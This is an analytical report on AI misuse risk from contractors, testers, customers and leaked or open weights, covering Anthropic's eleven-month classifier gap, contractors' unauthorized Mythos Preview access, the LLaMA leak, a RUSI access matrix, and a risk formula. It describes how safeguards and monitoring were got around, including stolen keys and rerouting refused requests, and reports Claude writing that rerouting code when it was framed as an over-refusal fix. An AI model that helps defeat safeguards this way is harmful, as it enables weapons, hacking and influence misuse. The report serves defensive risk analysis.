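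Developers also need testers who do not work for them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argue that commercial pressure and the pace of the work can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. The work of the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, seems to support this. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as showing that the institute was much better than the company's other sources at finding new jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers also bring expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

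Developers who want good testing have reason to give testers more than chat access. A tester who can only send questions can try a limited number of them and may misread why the model answers as it does. Access to the model's internal workings makes testing more reliable, but it also gives a dishonest tester more to steal.

Testers can also learn sensitive information. In an exercise meant to find vulnerabilities, a METR staff member attacked the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new ones, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Someone outside Anthropic therefore knew several ways around its monitoring.

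Academic researchers want access for their own studies, and partners want it for their products or security. The Next Web reported that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos Preview with organisations that maintain important software, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. A criminal can use such a flaw until somebody repairs it, so a partner's employee could obtain something worth selling by asking the model only legitimate questions.

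Developers often know much more about the organisations they give access to than about the people who use the model. Vendors screen the raters. Evaluation organisations agree terms with the developer and hire their own staff. Developers approve partner companies, which presumably decide which of their employees may log in. Individual researchers are an exception, since they may have to apply themselves, as they did for Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. OpenAI also has a programme that checks the identity of security researchers before giving them more permissive models.

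### Eleven months without the filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that these classifiers had not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026. During those eleven months, contractors on the platforms had about 133 million exchanges with the models, or roughly 2,700 each.

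The cause was a flag, a label on a request that controls how other software handles it. This flag was meant only for internal use and switched off blocking, presumably so that Anthropic's staff could study answers that the classifiers would have stopped. Traffic from the feedback platforms also carried the flag. The flag switched off logging too, so the requests never reached any of the company's review systems, and people could find them later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

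Blocking and logging should back each other up. If the classifier misses a dangerous request, a reviewer may still find it in the log, and a log full of requests the classifier should have blocked is a sign that it is not running. In this case, a single setting turned off both, which may be why the gap lasted so long.

Even so, the contractors' models were not automatically the helpful-only kind, because turning off classifiers does not remove a model's trained refusals.

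The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. The vendors' screening was weak, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have stopped even the less capable would-be weapon makers it plans for. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

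### What Anthropic concluded

To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

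They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a legitimate or harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This review is weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. If an attacker could easily get access through a red-teaming job, their questions would probably be among those 378 transcripts and look like everyone else's. A random sample of 30 had only about an 8% chance of including any particular transcript. Reading the other 348 would not have been a big job for a company of Anthropic's size, although a reader might still have been unable to tell a real attempt from a good test. The search also looked only for biological content, so it doesn't show whether contractors used the models for fraud or hacking.

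The argument from short conversations is also open to question. Mowshowitz agrees that long exchanges are probably more dangerous, but points out that a weapons project may be stuck on one problem, in which case a single answer could help a great deal.

Anthropic's conclusion is still probably right, mainly because very few people want to make a biological weapon and those who do face many obstacles that a chatbot cannot remove. But this suggests that the company was lucky in who its vendors hired, and it doesn't show that the vendors would have kept out someone who wanted to make such a weapon.

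Since the gap closed in April 2026, Anthropic has also corrected its previous risk report. When it published that report in February, the classifiers were still off, and it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. It now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. In August, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

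The company also said that finding this problem made it more likely that there were similar ones it had missed. Mowshowitz thinks the company is right to worry about this and is troubled by how long such mistakes last. He adds that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had found a route where no classifier was running and had not needed a jailbreak.

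### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Also in April 2026, people gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Press reports said a small group had used it through a vendor's computing environment since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) attributes the access to a chain of security failures at other companies. The group reportedly used information from an earlier data breach, and one company in the chain had allegedly suffered its own breach because of a supplier's fake security credentials.

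Anthropic's August report confirms a simpler account, in which a small number of contractors working for its data-labelling vendors exploited a security flaw to get an API key, a code that a program sends to prove that it may use a service. They then used models, including Mythos Preview, for things outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this after an outside tip in April.

The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

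These are probably two accounts of the same episode. The model, month and setting match, and a tip in April fits the two weeks from 7 to 21 April. But this is an inference, and the details about earlier breaches come from the press.

The contractors' reasons for using the model are less clear. Use outside their assigned work is misuse as defined here, even if they were only curious about a widely discussed model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. He agrees that nobody is likely to have used the model to make a biological weapon, but he worries far more about distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. A key makes this easier because a program can send requests all day, whereas a rater usually works through one conversation at a time.

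However, Anthropic discussed the incident in its report's section on chemical and biological weapons, but Mythos Preview's best-known danger was its hacking ability. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models. A low rating for biological risk does not show whether the contractors looked for flaws in other people's software.

The incident also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's policy of limited release, which offers little protection if people other than the approved partners can reach the model. The company had selected the partners that could use Mythos Preview, but contractors it had not selected worked close enough to its systems to find another way in.

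Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that, after incidents in environments run by third parties, it asked all the organisations that test its unreleased models with weakened cybersecurity safeguards to follow certain good practices. The request concerns testers, so it would not by itself improve the screening of raters.

### The LLaMA leak

Anthropic could shut the contractors out because the model was still on servers it controlled. Meta could not cut off access to LLaMA after the model's weights, which it had shared with approved researchers, leaked in 2023. The full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file can pass pieces of it to others. There was no central copy for Meta to take down, and it could not delete the copies already on people's computers.

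Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as "accidental exposure", a category for errors with no adversary. They blame human and technical mistakes made worse by inadequate protection. They cite a letter to Meta from US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who complained that the company had distributed LLaMA without restricting access to the underlying model.

Meta's loose arrangements made the leak possible, but they seem to be only half the explanation, because somebody still had to put the files on BitTorrent. If that person was an approved researcher, the leak was a misuse of access, even if they acted from a sincere belief that research should be open. Someone else may instead have taken the files from a careless researcher. The result for Meta was the same either way, but better vetting would have helped only in the first case.

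WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing messages, launched in 2023. Its creator claimed to have made it by training GPT-J, an openly released model, on material about malware. People who obtain a leaked model can train it in the same way, even though its developer never agreed to release it.

The old LLaMA copies matter little now because far better models are free to download. A leak matters most when the model can do something dangerous that public models cannot. If someone had copied the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's 90-minute response would have come too late.

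### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access expose a developer to which kinds of harm. Their project, which Google supported, covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models (those whose weights are not public). They consulted 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, governments and civil society, mainly through three workshops in late 2025.

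The resulting matrix rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. "High" means the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows the ratings for five of the risks, and a dash marks a combination rated not applicable.

| What the tester can access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting around safeguards | Use for real-world harm | Stolen credentials |
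|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
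| Connected tools and systems | – | – | Medium | – | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ability to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access overall, because a change persists and affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas a jailbreak affects one user for one session. Asking the model questions is among the safest kinds of access, but it still carries some risk because someone who sends enough questions can use the answers to train another model, a technique called distillation.

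The ratings describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely a tester is to attack or how much damage an attack would do. For example, the first row is rated "high" because people get around safeguards by sending requests. That rating is not evidence that testers often do so for bad purposes. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

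The matrix by Hurel and colleagues treats stolen credentials as not applicable to the "connected tools and systems" row, which seems to be a mistake. The access in that row includes the codes that let software into a service, such as API keys, and elsewhere in the study Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials among the risks of this access. The contractors used an API key to reach Mythos Preview.

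Outsiders can also misuse a model by stealing an honest tester's credentials. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to extract large volumes of data. Attackers could steal an evaluator's key in the same way.

The matrix would also have been little help in spotting Anthropic's feedback gap. It doesn't cover raters, and if it did, they would have belonged in the first row, among the lowest risks. Their access was dangerous because it had no classifiers or logging, and the matrix has no separate row for a model whose developer has switched off its safeguards. This omission also matters for the testers the study does cover, because they sometimes need such a model.

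### What RUSI recommends

Many of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend are standard computer security. Testers should have only the access that their task requires, with credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for ending access when the work is over. Developers should log sessions, and both sides should review them and agree in advance to report breaches. Testers who need the weights should work in a secure environment from which they cannot export anything. This would have made a leak like LLaMA's much harder, but it would also give researchers less freedom in how they work.

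The study also calls for screening individual testers, assessing an evaluator's security before giving it access, and requiring evaluators to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours about any newly discovered ability that could serve harmful purposes. It makes developers responsible for the technical controls, but evaluators share responsibility for most procedures and all contract terms.

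Automatic expiry might have shortened the contractors' use of Mythos Preview, depending on how long the key was meant to last. The feedback gap is a harder case because Anthropic already had classifiers and logging, but nobody noticed they were off for 50,000 people. A rule that requires logging also needs a check that the expected records are arriving.

Hurel and colleagues also want developers, evaluators and governments to agree on common terms for access. Each developer now decides case by case, and "adequate access" can mean different things in different contracts. Hurel and colleagues suggest three levels, which they take from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. At the first, a tester can only query the model and gets basic documentation. The second adds partial access to the model's internals, including the ability to fine-tune it. The third gives full access to the weights and training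 data.

They also want AI evaluators to work more closely with cybersecurity specialists, who have dealt with stolen passwords and forgotten accounts for decades. They want companies to share information about incidents, perhaps through a body like the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, in which technology firms coordinate their response to terrorist material. They say the matrix should change as evidence comes in.

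The call for more evidence is well founded, because few of the study's examples come from outsiders testing AI models. Its examples include the Drift thefts and a Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The next version of the matrix could use records like the disclosures Anthropic published about its contractors three months after the study.

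## Misuse by customers and the public

Someone has to approve raters and outside testers before they can use a model, but most customers need only an email address or phone number and, for the better models, a way to pay. Opening a model to customers may increase the number of people who can use it from thousands to hundreds of millions, and the developer knows very little about nearly all of them.

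The public usually gets a more restricted model than insiders do. It normally comes with trained refusals, classifiers and logging, and a developer that hosts the model can close any account. A customer who wants to do harm must therefore get past these safeguards or stick to requests that look harmless.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, covert influence, surveillance, scams, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. The users included criminals, suspected state agents, spyware companies and political activists. Many were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, such as China, Russia and Iran, and hid their location.

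The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except one distillation campaign, apparently by the Chinese company Zhipu, which tried Fable and gave up. This is some evidence that Fable's safeguards work, but it is limited because the public has had access to Fable only since June 2026 and has never had access to Mythos. For most of the period, ordinary customers could not have misused either model.

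### Three of the cases

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to help run propaganda on a local radio station. The user supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scored employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but Claude refused.

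Anthropic learned of this from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Anthropic removed the account and built automated checks for similar behaviour. It also rated the operation in the fourth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. However, the same investigators say Wagner created the station in 2017. The station already had its audience, and Claude mainly did the work of newsroom and personnel staff.

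A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. It had three programmes, one of them for a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and got others through. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

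Anthropic found the group through its own investigations, banned the accounts and passed information to outside partners. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. But before the ban, the group had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, so it could keep using them.

In the third case, in May 2026, a classifier stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The research aimed to change how easily the virus spreads and how well it evades immunity. Such work can help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. The company investigated further partly because the research was planned at a military institute.

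The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform concealed the scientists' location and used a service that kept no record of conversations. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to another company's model instead. Claude later wrote much of the code for this rerouting, after the platform's developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

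Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and notified governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and Claude continued to give editorial help with the chikungunya research. The classifier had blocked the requests it was built to stop, but it could not fully prevent the scientists from using Claude or stop them from using more permissive models elsewhere. Getting around a regional block also counts as misuse under this report's definition, whatever the purpose of the research.

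### What developers' reports cannot show

OpenAI publishes similar reports. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), is narrower than Anthropic's, and almost all of its case studies are about scams or covert influence. In the accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI says that people typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. One Chinese influence operator also used more than one AI model, so no single developer could have seen the whole operation.

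In a later OpenAI case, the model played only a small part. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both found influence campaigns that hardly anybody noticed. OpenAI put a set of posts about technology and tariffs in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, and Anthropic did the same with a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Cases like these may make AI propaganda look less effective than it is. Developers may catch some campaigns before they build an audience, and the people who run successful ones may also be better at avoiding detection.

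These reports are also an unreliable measure of how much misuse occurs, because they include only what developers detect. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. If that figure doubled the next year, the cause could be more misuse or better detection. A developer that reports no misuse may not be looking for it. The case studies aren't a representative sample either, since Anthropic chose them for being notable and new and says they are not typical.

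Developers can miss a lot of misuse. Anthropic found both the radio operation and the Kenyan campaign only after outside tips. It traced the Kenyan campaign after OpenAI noticed repeat offending on OpenAI's own platform. In other cases, no single conversation reveals the harm. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in the conversations revealed that the studio advertised its service as fully human and charged users to keep talking.

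Developers also cannot follow most operations once the output leaves their systems. Google can see somewhat more because it owns Mandiant, which investigates computer break-ins. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Mandiant's investigations and on use of Google's Gemini models. Evidence from victims can reveal attacks that used another developer's model or a downloaded one, though it will often be unclear how much the model helped.

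### Stolen accounts and keys

Some people misuse AI models through other people's accounts. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people it had not yet identified, as members of a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the group collected customer credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

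Some members of the group made tools for getting around the services' safeguards, and others adapted the tools and sold access, often at several prices. Their customers used the services to make prohibited pictures, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. Suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

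Microsoft believes the lawsuit will deter others. The group's quarrelling shows that the lawsuit alarmed its members, but the trade in stolen access has continued. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys in 2026 and sold them through brokers to unauthorised resellers.

Stolen API keys are useful because a service usually checks the key and not the person using it, so whoever holds the key has the customer's permissions. A thief can sell the key or use it to run a model at the customer's expense, and the activity will be logged under the customer's account. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. The 42 targets included European political parties, media and think tanks, and the activist got into at least 14 of them. Checking customers more carefully would not have prevented this, because the customers were genuine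 and an identity check at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account later.

A shared account causes a similar problem without any theft. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, an account that seemed to belong to one user was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. Anthropic could ban the account, but it could not assume that everyone using it had the same purpose.

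Keys that give more access are more valuable to thieves. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed, but the attacker was looking for the same early access that testers and partners have, and a key stolen from one of them might have provided it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer gives a strong "teacher" model many tasks, saves its answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities at a much lower cost than developing them independently. Developers routinely distill their own models, for instance to make smaller, cheaper versions.

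Distilling somebody else's model is more contentious. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones, so a customer who does this breaks an agreement. Breaking the agreement does not make distillation illegal, and Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate training method. It uses "illicit distillation" only for covert, unauthorised campaigns on an industrial scale, which it says typically rely on fraud, such as fake accounts opened with stolen credit cards.

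Between February and September 2026, Anthropic attributed campaigns of this kind to seven Chinese companies. It gives figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
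| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they do not rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was higher than Moonshot's. The totals also do not measure how much any company's models improved, and not every exchange was new training material. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot also passed its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar. Both companies' customers were probably unaware, and some of their requests contained passwords and confidential company documents.

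Distillation matters for misuse because a student can learn a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges it was trained on hardly mention those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude, so its account of the danger deserves some caution. But a student trained on a teacher's answers doesn't inherit the teacher's filters and account bans, so its developer has to add its own.

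Strong safeguards on one model may lead people to switch to another. Zhipu first tried to copy hacking abilities from Fable, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought these had weaker safeguards.

All seven companies that Anthropic accuses of copying are Chinese, but Google (2026) reports frequent attempts by private companies all over the world to extract its models' abilities.

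### Models that anyone can download

Developers could at least try to monitor all the customers discussed so far and cut off their access. Meta lost that control over LLaMA when its weights leaked, but other developers give it up deliberately by publishing a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, without an account.

The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this with further training. Licence terms may forbid harmful uses, but the developer has no usage logs to detect violations. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but those who want the ability will keep the old version.

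A consultant used Claude to write software that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service, and removed a warrant requirement from part of it. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work. But the system kept running because it produces its reports on people with a model that runs on local machines, presumably one with downloadable weights.

Outsiders can sometimes detect private use, because the largest models need expensive hardware that many people have to rent. The company that rents it out could ask customers what they are doing, or respond to complaints about them. But it has much less information than a developer that can read the requests, and a smaller model may need only a good personal computer.

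The case for publishing weights is nevertheless strong. A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Moonshot's customers, whose requests went to an American company without their knowledge, could have avoided this by running a downloaded model themselves. Researchers can study the model's internals and repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult when a developer may change or withdraw the model at any time. Users can adapt the model to a language or trade that its developer has no commercial reason to serve.

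Open release also spreads power more widely. If only a few companies control capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. People in countries they exclude have no access, or depend on resellers who may be stealing their data. Open weights are one remedy for the concentration of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, although people with enough hardware to run many copies will benefit most.

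These benefits apply to nearly all models, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Publishing a model that adds little to what people can already download gives criminals little new. If a model could find serious flaws in widely used software before anyone had repaired them, publishing it would give every attacker that ability at once. Developers can reduce this risk by first offering the model through their own servers and publishing the weights later, when they know more about how people use it and defenders have had time to prepare.

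## Estimating how large the risk is

To decide how strong the safeguards should be for each group of users, a developer has to estimate how much harm the group might do. It can usually count the people who have access. It knows far less about how many of them mean harm, how much the model would help those people, and how likely the developer is to stop them. Each of these can matter as much as the size of the group.

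### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity, categories they took from METR work that had not yet been published. Means is whether an insider is able, with the model's help, to cause the harm and hide it. Motive is whether they are inclined to. Opportunity is whether the developer's access controls and monitoring leave them a chance to do it undetected. A harmful act needs all three, so a developer can argue that it is safe by showing that any one is missing.

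A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues want a safety case to include the strongest objections to its own conclusion. They also want developers to explain any missing evidence, because a regulator cannot otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

Most of the evidence about means comes from testing the model. A developer would run experiments to measure how much its internal model helps people with biological, chemical or computer attacks, compared with public models. It would also report the model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, such as the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench, alongside those of public models. Finally, it would check whether the model refuses clearly harmful instructions from authorised staff, and how easily staff can get around its refusals.

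As evidence about motive, the developer would describe its background checks for high-risk roles, list breaches of security rules, malicious or not, and report how many people it had flagged as possible risks. This evidence is weak because a low number of flagged employees may mean either that the staff are loyal or that nobody is checking them. Delaney and colleagues accept that even excellent vetting will miss some people, especially foreign agents.

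Opportunity is easier to document. A developer can count the people at each level of access, including those who can use helpful-only versions or copy the weights. It can report whether it logs every interaction, whether it searches the logs for unusual patterns, and which operations need more than one person's approval. It can also hire testers to play a malicious insider, including one backed by a foreign intelligence service. These tests matter because a documented control can be switched off in practice, as Anthropic's classifiers were for its contractors.

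Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from lack of means to weaken most over time. Such an argument holds only for the current model and may fail for the next one, even if the staff and controls stay the same. This seems to have happened to Anthropic in 2026. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. By June, when it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic thought a model might now be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. It still rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. Its case now relied more on limits to opportunity and motive, through new classifiers for the public version and vetting of the people who would get the biological abilities without those classifiers.

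Delaney and colleagues expect motive to become the most important of the three in the long run. Their reasoning is mainly about models that might act on their own, and it applies less well to people. A developer can retrain a model and test its behaviour thousands of times but cannot do this to an employee. For misuse by people, opportunity is probably safer to rely on.

### Marginal risk

Delaney and colleagues ask developers for a safety case showing that internal use of a model adds no meaningful risk beyond that posed by public models and other tools. The safety case does not have to show that there is no risk. If anyone can download a model that gives the same dangerous help, denying an employee access to the internal one does not make anyone safer.

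The model has to be compared with the best alternative a would-be attacker could actually get. For an insider with a helpful-only model, that may be a somewhat weaker open-weight model that someone has already retrained to comply with everything, rather than the developer's own public product, with its refusals and classifiers.

One objection to measuring marginal risk is that each new public model raises the baseline and so makes the next one look harmless. Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, and developers consider a 10% increase too small to matter. After ten models, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, although no single release looked dangerous. Competing developers can produce the same effect if each compares its new model with the other's latest.

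Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer's staff often use short-lived variants of a model, and that many small changes can add up to a system much riskier than the one the developer last assessed.

Developers can avoid the problem by using a fixed baseline. When Anthropic assessed how much Mythos Preview could help with chemical and biological weapons, it measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. Developers can also report marginal and absolute risk separately. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 defines "marginal" risk as what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk as what would exist across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. A developer that reports absolute risk cannot excuse itself by saying that its competitors are just as dangerous.

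The objection is a good reason to supplement marginal risk, but not to replace it. A developer deciding whether to give 500 testers access next month needs to know how much that decision would add to the risk. A comparison with a fixed baseline would not show this, because most of the increase since 2023 would remain whatever the developer decided. But a government that wants to know whether AI has made attacks easier needs to know the total increase from a fixed baseline.

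Developers can make a large risk sound small by only comparing it with the risk from their competitors' models. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It adds that it does not consider this risk higher than for other models on the market. That may be true, but it is reassuring only if the other models are well protected.

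### An illustrative formula

The following formula is this reference's own illustration and not an established method. It estimates how many successful misuses a group would commit because of a model:

**expected successful misuses = people with access × share with harmful intent × uplift × chance of not being stopped**

Uplift here means the number of percentage points that access to the model adds to the chance that a person who tries to cause a certain harm will succeed. The formula therefore estimates marginal risk, which leaves out attacks that would have succeeded without the model. The figures in the table are invented and cover one year.

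| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 50,000 | 500 |
| Share with harmful intent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Uplift | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Chance of not being stopped | 50% | 50% |
| Expected successful misuses | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Group A could be a large pool of raters who use an ordinary model, and Group B a team one-hundredth the size with a stronger, less restricted one. In Group A, five people have harmful intent. The model raises each one's yearly chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, which would add 0.005 successes a year, but the developer stops half of them. Group B has an average of 0.5 people with harmful intent, but the model raises their chance of success by ten times as much, and the developer again stops half. Both groups therefore average 0.0025 successful misuses a year, or one every 400 years.

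If the developer raises the chance of stopping a misuse from 50% to 90%, the expected number of misuses per group falls from 0.0025 to 0.0005, because a tenth of attempts get through instead of half. Raising the chance to 99% would cut the number to 0.00005, while removing the safeguards altogether would bring it to 0.005. The first improvements prevent the most misuse in absolute terms. Stopping half of all attempts instead of none prevents 0.0025 expected misuses per group, while going from 90% to 99% prevents only 0.00045.

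### Where the formula fails

A developer can count the people it has given access to, but not those using stolen keys or shared accounts. Nobody knows what share of people with access intend harm. If a developer watches 500 employees for a year and finds no attempted misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000 by a standard statistical rule of thumb, which is six times the figure for Group B. It could also be a thousand times lower. Even this estimate assumes that the developer would have noticed an attempt.

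The chance of stopping a misuse is uncertain too. A developer can test its safeguards against attacks its own testers invent, but real attackers will choose others. The estimate also has to cover a whole project, not just a single request. If a safeguard stops half of people's attempts and they can try again, 97% of people will get through within five tries. But if one detection ends a person's access, longer projects are more likely to be stopped. With a 10% chance of detection at each request, only about 12% of people would complete a project that needs 20 requests.

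Multiplying averages can also give a wrong estimate, because the people whom a model helps most may be the hardest to catch. Suppose that half of the would-be attackers in Group B are clumsy, get no help from the model, and are always stopped by the developer. The other half are skilled and never stopped, and the model raises their chance of success by two percentage points. The average uplift is still one percentage point and the average chance of being stopped is 50%, but the expected number of successful misuses is 0.005, twice what the formula gives.

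The formula also leaves out collusion. An engineer who can read the weights and a colleague who reviews the security logs could together carry out a theft that neither could manage alone. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive operation fails if they are colluding.

The formula also counts a stolen copy of the weights as one misuse, the same as one successful scam, even though the theft creates a new group of users, of unknown size, whom the developer cannot stop. It has no term for severity either, so it gives the same result for a fraud expected once in 400 years, which a company might accept, and a 1 in 400 chance each year of an engineered pandemic, which nobody should accept.

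The formula can help compare options, such as whether a developer would reduce the risk more by halving the number of testers or by improving the monitoring of all of them. Its inputs are too uncertain for it to forecast how much misuse there will be.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure uplift by experiment, unlike intent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of its kind in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

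The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant belonged to.

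Of the 77 participants with access to AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants with access succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through most of the procedures, even when they didn't finish them.

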